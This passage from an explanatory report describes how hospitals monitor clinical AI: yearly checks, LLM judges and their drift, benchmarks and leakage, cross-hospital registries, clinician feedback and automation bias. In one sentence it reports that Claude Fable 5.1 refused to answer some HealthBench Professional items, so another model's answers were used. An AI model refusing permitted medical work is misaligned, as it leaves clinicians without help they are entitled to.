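A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between yearly checks, so on average it will last six months before the next one. In the screening example, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would cause an average of about 290 additional missed cases before the yearly check, and up to 584 in the worst case. The one-off test against outcomes would detect the fall after 54 additional missed cases. For a fall to 75%, the average would be 73 with a yearly check and 33 with the one-off test. A yearly check adds little delay only when the fall is very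 small, because a fall to 78% takes 317 days of cases to detect anyway. Yearly checks are therefore a reasonable backstop against slow decline, but they cannot be the main safeguard for a model whose errors endanger patients.

Brady and colleagues acknowledge the delay and advise more frequent checks where failure would be dangerous, with an extra check when the manufacturer releases a new version or when scanners, protocols or patients change. They also suggest continuously comparing a model's output with the radiologist's final report, which requires no additional reading. However, a radiologist who has seen the output may repeat its mistakes in the report, so this comparison can overstate the model's accuracy. Even a yearly check would be an improvement in many places. In a survey cited in the statement, a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI tools' diagnostic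 accuracy.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the outputs of another model. It can read thousands of outputs, so experts can check a sample of its scores and examine the cases it flags.

Croxford and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin and the records company Epic tested language models as judges of 40 summaries of real patients' records. They gave each model the notes and rubric that seven physicians had used. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents.

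The correlation can overstate how closely the judge agrees with physicians. The researchers used a version that measures consistency, so a judge that scored every summary exactly one point too high would still get a perfect result. This judge's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher on a five-point scale. The comparison also used the medians of seven judge runs and seven physicians, which smooths out individual errors. On a second task, listing patients' diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

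Narrower questions also suit language models used as judges. Grolleau and colleagues had physicians choose three essential facts for each of 30 patients, then asked ten language models whether each summary contained them. The models' majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians, with a kappa of 0.81 for summaries from one system and 0.75 for another. This agreement was at least comparable to a single physician's, although the confidence intervals were wide. The method cannot detect the omission of a fact that the physicians did not choose.

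In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge and the physicians assigned the same category to 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. But the judge passed 35 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered wrong. If physicians had read only the 372 answers the judge marked as wrong, they would have found the other 322 while reading less than a third of all the answers. They would also need to read a random sample of the 913 answers the judge passed to learn about the 35 it missed. Similarly, experts who review only the cases a clinical model flags will miss errors in the cases it doesn't flag.

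High overall agreement can hide poor detection of the most dangerous outputs. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that a judge underestimated the risk in only 4.5% of its comparisons with individual clinicians. But when the clinicians' consensus rating was that a chatbot's response had a high potential for harm, the judges tested gave the same rating only 77% to 85% of the time.

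The most critical evidence comes from *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested six judges on German hospital texts. Even a judge chosen for its close match with the experts scored 57.2% of items differently from the experts. It rated accuracy too generously and thoroughness too harshly. The judge that caught the most errors still missed 10% of those that experts considered major or critical, and it raised many false alarms. The weakest setup missed 87%. When the judges chose between two summaries, reversing their order changed 17% to 34% of the choices.

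These results come from one hospital and from models that hospitals can run on their own computers, so stronger commercial models might do better. Still, the results show that a hospital cannot rely on a published agreement figure and needs to validate a judge on its own texts and task.

### When the judge drifts or shares the model's errors

A judge's mistakes matter more when errors are rare. The Mayo Clinic judge caught 90.2% of wrong answers and wrongly marked 5.4% of correct ones. The assistant was wrong so often, 28% of the time, that these mistakes nearly cancelled out, and the judge's estimate of 29% was close. If the same judge monitored a model with a 2% error rate, it would mark 7.1% of outputs as wrong, and three out of four of those would be correct. The hospital can adjust for this:

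true error rate = (share the judge marks − 0.054) / (0.902 − 0.054)

For 7.1%, the formula gives an error rate of 2%. But the adjustment works only while the judge stays the same. If the supplier updates the judge and it begins to mark 7.4% of correct outputs as wrong, the formula will give an error rate of 4.3%, and the hospital will investigate a model that has not changed. An update that made the judge more lenient could hide a real decline.

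To tell the two apart, a hospital can keep a set of cases that experts have already scored and run the judge on it every month. If the judge's scores on those cases change, it has drifted. The set needs new cases regularly, because it can't test the judge on kinds of error it doesn't contain. The hospital should also record the judge's exact version and instructions, since Pakull and colleagues found that rewording the instructions improved some judges and made others worse.

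A judge may also share the errors of the model it checks. Mayo Clinic's assistant and its judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model had learned an outdated rule about when to stop a blood thinner before surgery, the assistant might repeat the rule and the judge might accept it. The judge had access to its own approved clinical guidance, which reduces this risk for questions the guidance covers.

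Evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour their own writing. Croxford and colleagues found no sign that agreement with physicians depended on which model had written a summary. Pakull and colleagues found that all six judges leaned towards machine-written text, including judges that had not written it. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge chosen because it matched them closely preferred it in 66.3%. Switching to a different company's model may therefore remove some shared errors but not the bias towards machine-written text.

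Combining judges doesn't reliably help either. Stanford's ten-model vote did better than any of its members, but groups of judges had no clear benefit in the German audit, and in the Wisconsin study they agreed less closely with physicians than a single judge did. A random sample that experts score without seeing the judge's verdict remains the only direct check on errors the models share.

### Mount Sinai's assurance laboratory

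Review on this scale needs a permanent team. Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, has an AI Assurance Lab that tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that the lab looks for poor performance, bias and unintended harm, then advises the group's AI governance team. According to Mount Sinai's *Governance and Safety*, the lab also runs simulated clinical workflows and works with start-ups and drug companies.

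TechTarget describes the lab as independent. It can be independent of the team that built or bought a tool, but it is still part of the organisation that wants to use it. One of its sponsors is Digital and Technology Partners, the department that owns the group's AI policy (Mount Sinai, *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy*, 2025).

Mount Sinai has more than 100 AI uses in operation and developed about a third of them in-house. Having two physicians each review 50 charts a month per use, at 10 minutes a chart, would take about 1,700 hours a month for 100 uses, the working time of roughly ten full-time staff. Many of these uses are back-office tools with no charts to review, but the workload explains why the lab concentrates on higher-risk ones. Besides reading charts, staff may have to map how clinicians use each tool, design and run the tests, and set up monitoring.

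The group is now testing whether a commercial platform, Signal 1, can reduce this work, starting with four technologies that include a tool for clinicians' inbox messages, a predictive model built in-house and an imaging application. Inova Health in Virginia, which helped develop the platform, adds 12 or more AI features a month and found that choosing measures for each one from scratch took too long. It now begins with a standard set that it estimates covers about 95% of what a tool needs, and staff add the rest. Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, Robbie Freeman, told TechTarget that the group cannot yet automate the full process but can shorten it. Before expanding its use of the platform, Mount Sinai will check whether it matches the lab's existing methods with less staff time.

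## Comparison with external benchmarks and other hospitals

A hospital's own data can show that a model's performance has declined, but often not whether the cause is the hospital, the model or a wider change in medicine. An outside comparison can help, and the term covers two methods. A hospital can run the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of cases from elsewhere, or it can compare the model's live results with those of other hospitals that use the same model.

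### What a fixed test set can reveal

A benchmark score is an average over a list of n cases with inputs x and correct answers y:

score = (1/n) × sum over all cases of g(f(x), y)

Here f is the model and g is the rule for grading an answer. The formula doesn't depend on the hospital's current patients. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, so the score won't change unless someone changes the model, the cases or the grading.

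Suppose the screening model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% because the hospital has begun to admit a different kind of patient. On an outside test set with 500 positives, the model flagged 400 before the change and will flag the same 400 after it. A hospital that relied on this test would see no change in performance while the model missed 1.6 more patients a day. The test also can't detect the effects of new scanners, coding rules or treatments at the hospital.

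Rerunning a fixed set of stored test cases is a very good way to detect changes in the model or its software. If a deterministic model gives a different output for even one case, something in the system has changed, and no statistical test is needed. The hospital should compare outputs case by case, because an update that corrects 20 answers and makes 20 others wrong leaves the overall score unchanged. It should also enter the test cases as early in the process as possible, since cases that go straight into the model cannot reveal a fault in the data feed.

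A fixed test set is therefore poor at detecting changes in patients, but it can help staff find out why live performance has fallen. If the model's outputs on the test set are identical to before, staff can look for the cause in the patients, equipment or labels. If the outputs have changed, they should check the model's version and software first.

Language models are harder to benchmark because they can answer the same question differently each time. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged the answers of a language model that extracts information for reports on sepsis care. Its repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when it had to identify infections. A hospital therefore has to run a benchmark several times to learn how much the score normally varies. If a model answers 50 of 500 questions correctly about half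 the time and never changes its other answers, its score will vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so a fall of half a point could easily be due to chance.

### Refreshing the test set

Fixed test sets also go out of date. When a guideline changes, some stored answers become wrong, and a model that follows the new guideline scores lower. Using newer cases solves this problem but makes scores harder to compare.

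A model's score can fall from one year to the next because the test has become harder, even if the model has improved. Suppose a model scores 80% on last year's test, and its updated version scores 74% on this year's. If the old version scores 71% on this year's test, the new cases are 9 points harder for it, and the update has improved performance on them by 3 points. The hospital can't run the old version on the new test once the provider has withdrawn it, so it should also keep some cases the same from year to year.

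### Public benchmarks for medical language models

OpenAI's HealthBench is an open collection of 5,000 health conversations in which a language model grades the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

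Other groups have assembled broader benchmark suites. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models on a range of medical tasks. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) combines 30 open benchmarks and tests 61 models on them. CHI-Bench, which the company actAVA.ai announced in *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), tests whether AI agents can complete long administrative tasks such as requesting insurers' approval.

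The table combines 2026 results from Warner and colleagues, actAVA.ai, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and a *Nature Medicine* study described in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| Benchmark | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro 97.4%, GPT-5.2 94.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.2% |
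| HealthBench | 500 of its items | GPT-5.2 88, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.3, Claude Opus 4.6 77 (out of 100) |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' requests | GPT-6 Astra 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 58.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1% |
| MedXpertQA, part of Medmarks | Expert-level questions | Average of about 24% across models |
| CHI-Bench | 75 administrative workflows | Best agent 28% |

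MedQA is close to saturation, meaning the best models score too near the maximum for the test to distinguish them, but it can still detect a decline in a model's performance. Gemini's 97.4% corresponds to 13 errors in 500 questions, and if a later version made 30, chance would be unlikely to explain the increase. But this kind of exam provides little information about other abilities, such as writing a summary without leaving out an allergy.

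Leakage is a more serious problem for monitoring. If a benchmark's answers end up in a model's training data, the model may recall them and keep passing even after its reasoning gets worse. Hospitals can rarely rule this out. TechTarget notes that the makers of specialised clinical tools do not publish their training methods. MedHELM relies largely on restricted data, which are less likely to leak, but Warner and colleagues object that other researchers cannot reproduce its results.

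*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* changes benchmark questions to test whether high scores on MedQA and HealthBench reflect reasoning rather than memorised answers. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the answer options affected some models' choices, particularly those of smaller models and Grok 4. These models' scores therefore depend partly on how a question is laid out, although this does not prove leakage.

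The choice of grader can change a benchmark score more than the choice of model. El Español's *La startup española que gana a ChatGPT en medicina* (2026) reports that the Madrid company TietAI had three language models grade the same HealthBench Professional answers, and the scores differed by up to 9.5 points. That is about three times the 2.9-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's table, although TietAI sells a competing product and has an interest in questioning OpenAI's figures. A hospital that tracks a benchmark over time has to keep the grader's version fixed, as with any LLM judge.

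Scores also depend on the product around the model. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, published by Becker's, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. OpenAI's later table lists the best result at any effort setting, and OpenAI warns that its research environment can produce slightly different output from the public product. Hospitals should therefore run a benchmark on their own installation instead of relying on the published score. They should also record raw scores, because a model's win rate, which Warner and colleagues use for ranking, can fall when stronger models join the list even if the model itself has not changed.

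In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2.8 points lower than Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional, so the update may have made the model worse. But the benchmark has only 525 conversations. If scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of 35 points, each model's average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the gap could be chance. Fable 5.1's score also includes answers from another model, Claude Opus 5, which OpenAI used when Fable 5.1 refused to reply.

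An average can hide a dangerous change in a small group of cases. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. About 15 of them (4.5%) involved a suicidal crisis, and about 3 involved psychosis. If a model went from perfect answers to useless ones in all 15 crisis conversations, its score on the full benchmark would drop by 0.3 points. The paper recommends reporting results for each clinical area, but 15 conversations are too few to detect anything except a very large decline.

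### Do benchmark scores predict performance in care?

The study TechTarget describes offers some indirect evidence. Twelve clinicians judged answers to 100 real clinical queries without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the three general-purpose models to two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models had also scored higher on MedQA and HealthBench, so the benchmark rankings of the two groups matched the clinicians' preference. But the HealthBench gap between the groups was at least 14 points, so the study doesn't show that a difference of 2 or 3 points matters. It also measured the quality of answers, not patient outcomes.

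OpenAI's comparison with doctors has the same limit, because it covers only written replies to difficult requests, which are a small part of a doctor's work. Becker's reports that physicians' written answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, below GPT-5.4's 48.1, even with unlimited time and internet access. About a third of the examples came from attempts to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations.

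Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce even for regulated AI products. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials. Just three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* that no settled benchmarks exist for generative AI in health care. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests of agents that carry out a series of steps should assess the safety of the process as well as the final answer. For example, an agent can reach the right diagnosis after ordering a risky and unnecessary scan.

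### Testing for changes before they happen

A fixed test set can't detect a change in a hospital's patients, but developers can add likely changes to it, such as images from another make of scanner or records with missing results, and measure how far performance falls. Many developers skip these robustness tests. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them.

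The most common evidence, given for 33.3% of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this weak because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. If all of them come from large teaching hospitals with similar scanners, consistent results reveal little about how a model would perform at a rural clinic. Developers had tested 9.8% of the models on data from external sites and 5.9% on data with a deliberate shift.

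The review recommends a written list of the changes each product must withstand. For a program that drafts MRI reports, the list would include scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults and typing errors in the user's instructions. A hospital could ask for this list before buying a model and compare it with its own equipment and plans. The test data also have to resemble real records. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that evaluation data often differ from routine clinical data in structure and completeness.

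### Comparing live results between hospitals

Other hospitals provide a comparison group that a single hospital lacks. The count of sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals, for instance, suggested that Michigan's surge in 2020 was part of a wider effect of the pandemic and not a fault in its own installation. The pattern of decline indicates where to look first:

| Which hospitals get worse | Likely cause |
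|---|---|
| Only one | Its data feeds, equipment, coding or working habits |
| All of them at about the same time | A change in the disease, treatment or guidelines, or an update that reached everyone at once |
| One after another, in the order they installed an update | The update |
| Only those with one make of scanner | The scanner or its software |

Pooling data also speeds up detection of small, general declines. In the earlier screening example, a hospital with 8 positives a day needed 317 days of cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 78%. Ten such hospitals pooling their data would need 32 days.

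But pooling can hide a local fault. If sensitivity falls to 60% at one of the ten hospitals and stays at 80% at the others, the pooled figure falls only to 78%. The pooled test would again take 32 days to detect the fall, while the affected hospital could detect it from its own data in 4 days. Both times exclude the 30-day wait for labels. A shared monitor therefore has to check each hospital separately as well as the total.

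### Adjusting for different patients

A model's overall sensitivity can differ between hospitals even if it detects each stage of a disease equally well at all of them. Suppose it detects 90% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones everywhere. At one hospital, 80% of patients with the disease have an advanced case, so overall sensitivity is 84%. At another, only 40% do, and sensitivity is 72%. The difference arises because the second hospital sees patients earlier, but it could be mistaken for a problem there.

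Direct standardisation removes this difference by applying each hospital's results to the same mix of patients. If that mix is 60% advanced and 40% early cases, both hospitals have a sensitivity of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%. If one hospital's adjusted figure later falls to 70%, a change in the mix of early and advanced cases can't be the reason.

Noori and colleagues found an example of such differences within one health system. Mount Sinai's model for missed appointments predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening visits, but they missed 58.5%. At other times, it predicted too many missed visits. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments and 5.9% of the rest. A hospital with many evening clinics might therefore appear to have installed the model badly.

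Adjusting for the time of day would make that comparison fairer, but it would also hide the model's poor performance on evening patients. Hospitals should look at both adjusted and unadjusted results. They should also avoid adjusting for a possible cause of the fault. For example, if a new scanner makes the model miss tumours, adjusting for scanner type would remove the difference that staff need to see.

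Adjustment works only for factors that every hospital records in the same way. Differences in billing codes or in how often doctors order a definitive test can look like differences in model performance. Comparing each hospital's change from its own baseline removes the differences that stay constant. A hospital that begins to code sepsis differently will still seem to have a failing model, so hospitals in the group need to report such changes along with their results.

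### Registries and shared logs

The American College of Radiology already runs a registry of this kind, Assess-AI, for imaging tools. Sites send in the AI's results with details of each exam, and the registry compares them with radiologists' reports and with other sites' results. Agreement with those reports can overstate a tool's accuracy if the radiologists saw its output.

Most other clinical AI has nothing comparable. ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, said in August 2026 that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong or misleading outputs.

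Comparing hospitals is difficult partly because they record the use of AI in different ways, or not at all. Noori and colleagues propose a common format called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header with the time and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, any intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and the user's feedback. The outcome and feedback can be added later. Because every record includes the time and model version, hospitals could check whether performance fell earlier at those that installed an update earlier.

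MedLog is a published specification with working software, and four sites have tried it. The trials in Bern, Ho Chi Minh City, San Diego and New York ranged from 15 to 791,319 patients. Each site used a different model, so the trials could not compare one model's performance across hospitals. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could pool records without patients' identities, or analyse them together while each hospital keeps its own data. That would require hospitals, AI suppliers and medical records companies to agree on common interfaces between their systems.

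The Bern trial shows why pooling data would be useful. A CUSUM chart tracked the difference in AUC between men and women for the circulatory-failure model. In early February 2026, the difference reached 0.311 and the chart briefly rose to 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225. The researchers think small numbers of patients in each 18-day period caused the spike, because the chart soon fell again. Several intensive care units using the same model could have tested that explanation sooner.

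A public comparison of AI-enabled devices across US hospitals is still only a plan. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had received a contract from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to analyse 12 months of performance data from these devices in a group of hospitals. ECRI will publish the results on web dashboards and test selected devices in its own laboratory. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If data collection starts only after recruitment ends, a full year of results won't be available before spring 2028.

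How useful the contract is for monitoring drift will depend on details ECRI has not yet settled with the hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was looking for hospitals to help build the evaluation framework. To distinguish a local fault from a general one, dashboards would need to separate results by device version and adjust for patient mix. They would also need to show new data promptly.

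The project covers AI-enabled medical devices, of which the FDA has authorised more than 1,600. Tobey and colleagues point out that many AI tools in health care fall outside the agency's oversight, so hospitals that use them can't rely on this system. For now, they can form a small group with other users of the same model, agree on definitions and compare results every month. Schabacker similarly advises buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those users' patients and working conditions are comparable.

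## Feedback and incident reports from clinicians

Active feedback includes ratings, formal incident reports and complaints like those Michigan's nurses made about the sepsis alerts. The software also records traces of how clinicians use a model, such as which alerts they override, how they edit a draft and how long they take to accept it. These traces cover nearly every case and take no extra time from clinicians, but they don't show why a clinician did something. Active feedback often gives the reason, but only for the few cases that someone decides to report.

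### What clinicians notice that statistics miss

Clinicians can notice unexpected faults that a monitor can miss because it tracks only measures chosen in advance. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave an example at an April 2026 workshop, in slides that appear with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A check for missing sections or unusual length would not catch this error.

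*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault from an audit of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In one consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. Published classifications of scribe errors had no category for this, so a monitor built on them would not have counted it.

Clinicians also see when a model's output is right but the workflow around it has failed, such as when an accurate alert goes to a nurse whose shift has ended. In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that physicians can detect such failures, and subtle drift, when automated monitoring misses them. Their commentary offers no data on how often physicians do.

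Traces of use, such as edits to a draft, can reveal patterns too minor for anyone to report. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes and found that when clinicians replaced text, they added hedging more often than they removed it. A doctor who changes "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" is unlikely to file a report, but thousands of such edits suggest that the drafts overstate certainty. The pattern differed between vendors. If it changed suddenly after a software update, a hospital would have reason to investigate.

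### From a missed patient to a report

A hospital learns of a model's error from its staff only if a clinician sees the case, recognises the error and reports it. Someone then has to connect that report with similar ones. Suppose in the screening example that clinicians later see the true diagnosis of half of the missed patients, realise in a fifth of those cases that the model had cleared the patient, and report a tenth of the errors they recognise. Then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 1 missed patient in 100 leads to a report.

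At a sensitivity of 80%, the model misses 1.6 patients a day, or 144 a quarter, and the hospital receives an average of 1.4 reports a quarter. If sensitivity falls to 60%, misses double to 3.2 a day and reports rise to 2.9 a quarter. The hospital could not reliably tell this increase from chance. Even if the model had not changed, three or more reports would arrive in about one quarter in six, and after misses doubled, the hospital would still receive one or none in about one quarter in five.

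The hospital could keep false alarms rare by investigating only when it receives five reports in a quarter. It would then take an average of six quarters to notice the doubling, and by that time the model would have missed about 870 more patients. The CUSUM chart described earlier needs about 34 days, including the wait for labels. The number of reports also depends on staff habits, so a training session that persuades clinicians to report twice as many errors would raise the count as much as a doubling of misses.

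Missed patients are especially hard to notice because no alert appears. The same model raises about 24 false alerts a day, and each one interrupts somebody. If clinicians report 1 in 100 of these alerts too, the hospital will receive 21 complaints about false alerts each quarter and one or two about missed patients. A team that responds only to complaints may raise the alert threshold, which would make the model miss more patients.

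Real reporting rates can be just as low. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that UCSF physicians typed into the Abridge scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 encounters, or 0.93%. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one submitted 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. If that physician had gone on leave, the volume of feedback would have dropped sharply even if the scribe had not changed.

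After the researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, the largest group of the remaining 390 concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, but they appear to come largely from one specialist, so they aren't evidence that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine. The first attempt at automatic sorting classed 148 of the original 467 comments as noise, although many clearly described safety problems.

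A note that drew no comment may still be wrong, because physicians may correct an error without reporting it, as Dai and colleagues point out. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of the notes they audited, depending on the standard. Even at the lower rate, UCSF would have about 14,000 faulty notes, or 36 for every comment about safety. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different consultations and defined errors differently, and because Fox and colleagues used AI models to verify the errors.

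### When clinicians accept a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong output because a machine produced it. Clinicians who accept an error this way do not report it because they believe the output is correct.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues mentioned earlier. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm. The table shows how often readers gave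 the right answer.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms: right suggestion | Mammograms: wrong suggestion | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false findings, while even very experienced mammogram readers followed many of the wrong suggestions. Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, so the difference between the studies may be partly chance. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is an unusually high error rate. Radiologists might respond differently to a real tool that makes fewer mistakes.

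Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment with hospital clinicians. The Hospitalist reports that 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed written cases of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations but fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model. Explanations did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

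Doctors also overlook errors in text. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately.

Feedback is useful for discovering new kinds of error even at this modest catch rate. If each doctor independently has a 30% chance of noticing a recurring error, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten doctors will notice it. But because doctors miss so many errors, feedback is a poor measure of how common errors are. If 100 drafts a month contain an important error, and doctors notice 30% of these errors and report a tenth of those they notice, the hospital receives three reports. If the number of errors doubles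 while doctors grow used to the tool and notice only 15%, the hospital still receives three reports.

### What overrides and edits can mean

A fall in the number of edits can mean that drafts have improved or that doctors are reading them less carefully. The table uses invented numbers to show both cases.

| Situation | Drafts with an important error | Share of errors doctors correct | Drafts corrected | Signed notes still wrong |
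|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Drafts improve | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Doctors read less carefully | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

The share of drafts that are corrected halves in both cases, but the share of signed notes that are wrong halves in one case and triples in the other.

Clinicians make many edits for reasons other than correcting errors. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a physician to approve. In simulated consultations, physicians edited the notes often, mainly to shorten them. Independent raters found no significant improvement in the quality of care from these edits. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, clinicians described how time pressure and documentation requirements affected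 what they changed. A new hospital requirement could therefore raise the edit rate even if the drafts stayed the same.

Hospitals commonly measure edits by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. Changing "continue" to "stop" barely affects this number, but deleting a correct but wordy paragraph raises it a lot. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* similarly criticizes text-similarity scores for not showing what changed. Classifying each edit by its purpose is more useful. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates global edits, which most clinicians would make to the same draft, from personal ones, which reflect individual taste. For example, adding a specialist consultation that the draft left out is probably a global edit. An increase in global edits is stronger evidence that drafts have gotten worse than an increase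 in all edits.

If clinicians already edit almost every AI-drafted reply they send, the edit rate also can't rise much when drafts get worse. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Clinicians may respond to worse drafts by discarding more of them, so a hospital needs to count discarded drafts too.

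Override rates have similar problems. The screening model's alerts are wrong 79% of the time, so clinicians who judged every alert correctly would override 79% of them. If sensitivity fell to 60% and the number of false alerts stayed the same, the correct override rate would rise only to 83%. A small change in clinicians' patience could easily hide that increase.

Agreement with a model is equally hard to interpret. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A usage log would record all these cases as agreement.

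The time a clinician spends on a draft is informative mainly when it is very short. At UCSF, the average progress note is now 5,961 characters, or about 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. A doctor who signs such a note after five seconds can't have read all of it. But a note that stays open for ten minutes may reflect careful reading, a bad draft or a phone call. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing could offset the gain. If that saving grew, the hospital would need to check whether clinicians were reading less.

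### How UCSF monitors AI scribes

UCSF uses both feedback and traces in its monitoring programme, the Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC). UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains how the team chose measures for AI scribes:

1. The team collected possible measures from published studies, added others and grouped them by area.
2. A panel of clinicians, researchers, data scientists and AI officers rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility.
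3. Small groups worked out the data source, sample and analysis for each measure that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility.
4. The full panel reviewed the final set before UCSF began using it.

AMIA's *Transforming Clinical Documentation* (2025), a conference programme, reports that this process produced 14 measure concepts, covering fairness, robustness, workflow, value and clinicians' experience. The feasibility threshold keeps measurement practical, but it can exclude important measures, such as one scoring 9 for importance but 4 for feasibility. Hospitals that copy this process should keep a list of such measures and check them occasionally by expert review.

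Yazdany's slides list automation bias and deskilling (the loss of skills through reliance on AI) among the areas UCSF monitors. The team also tracks whether physicians' editing of the history and treatment-plan sections changes over time. A later section covers a statistical experiment on UCSF's scribe notes.

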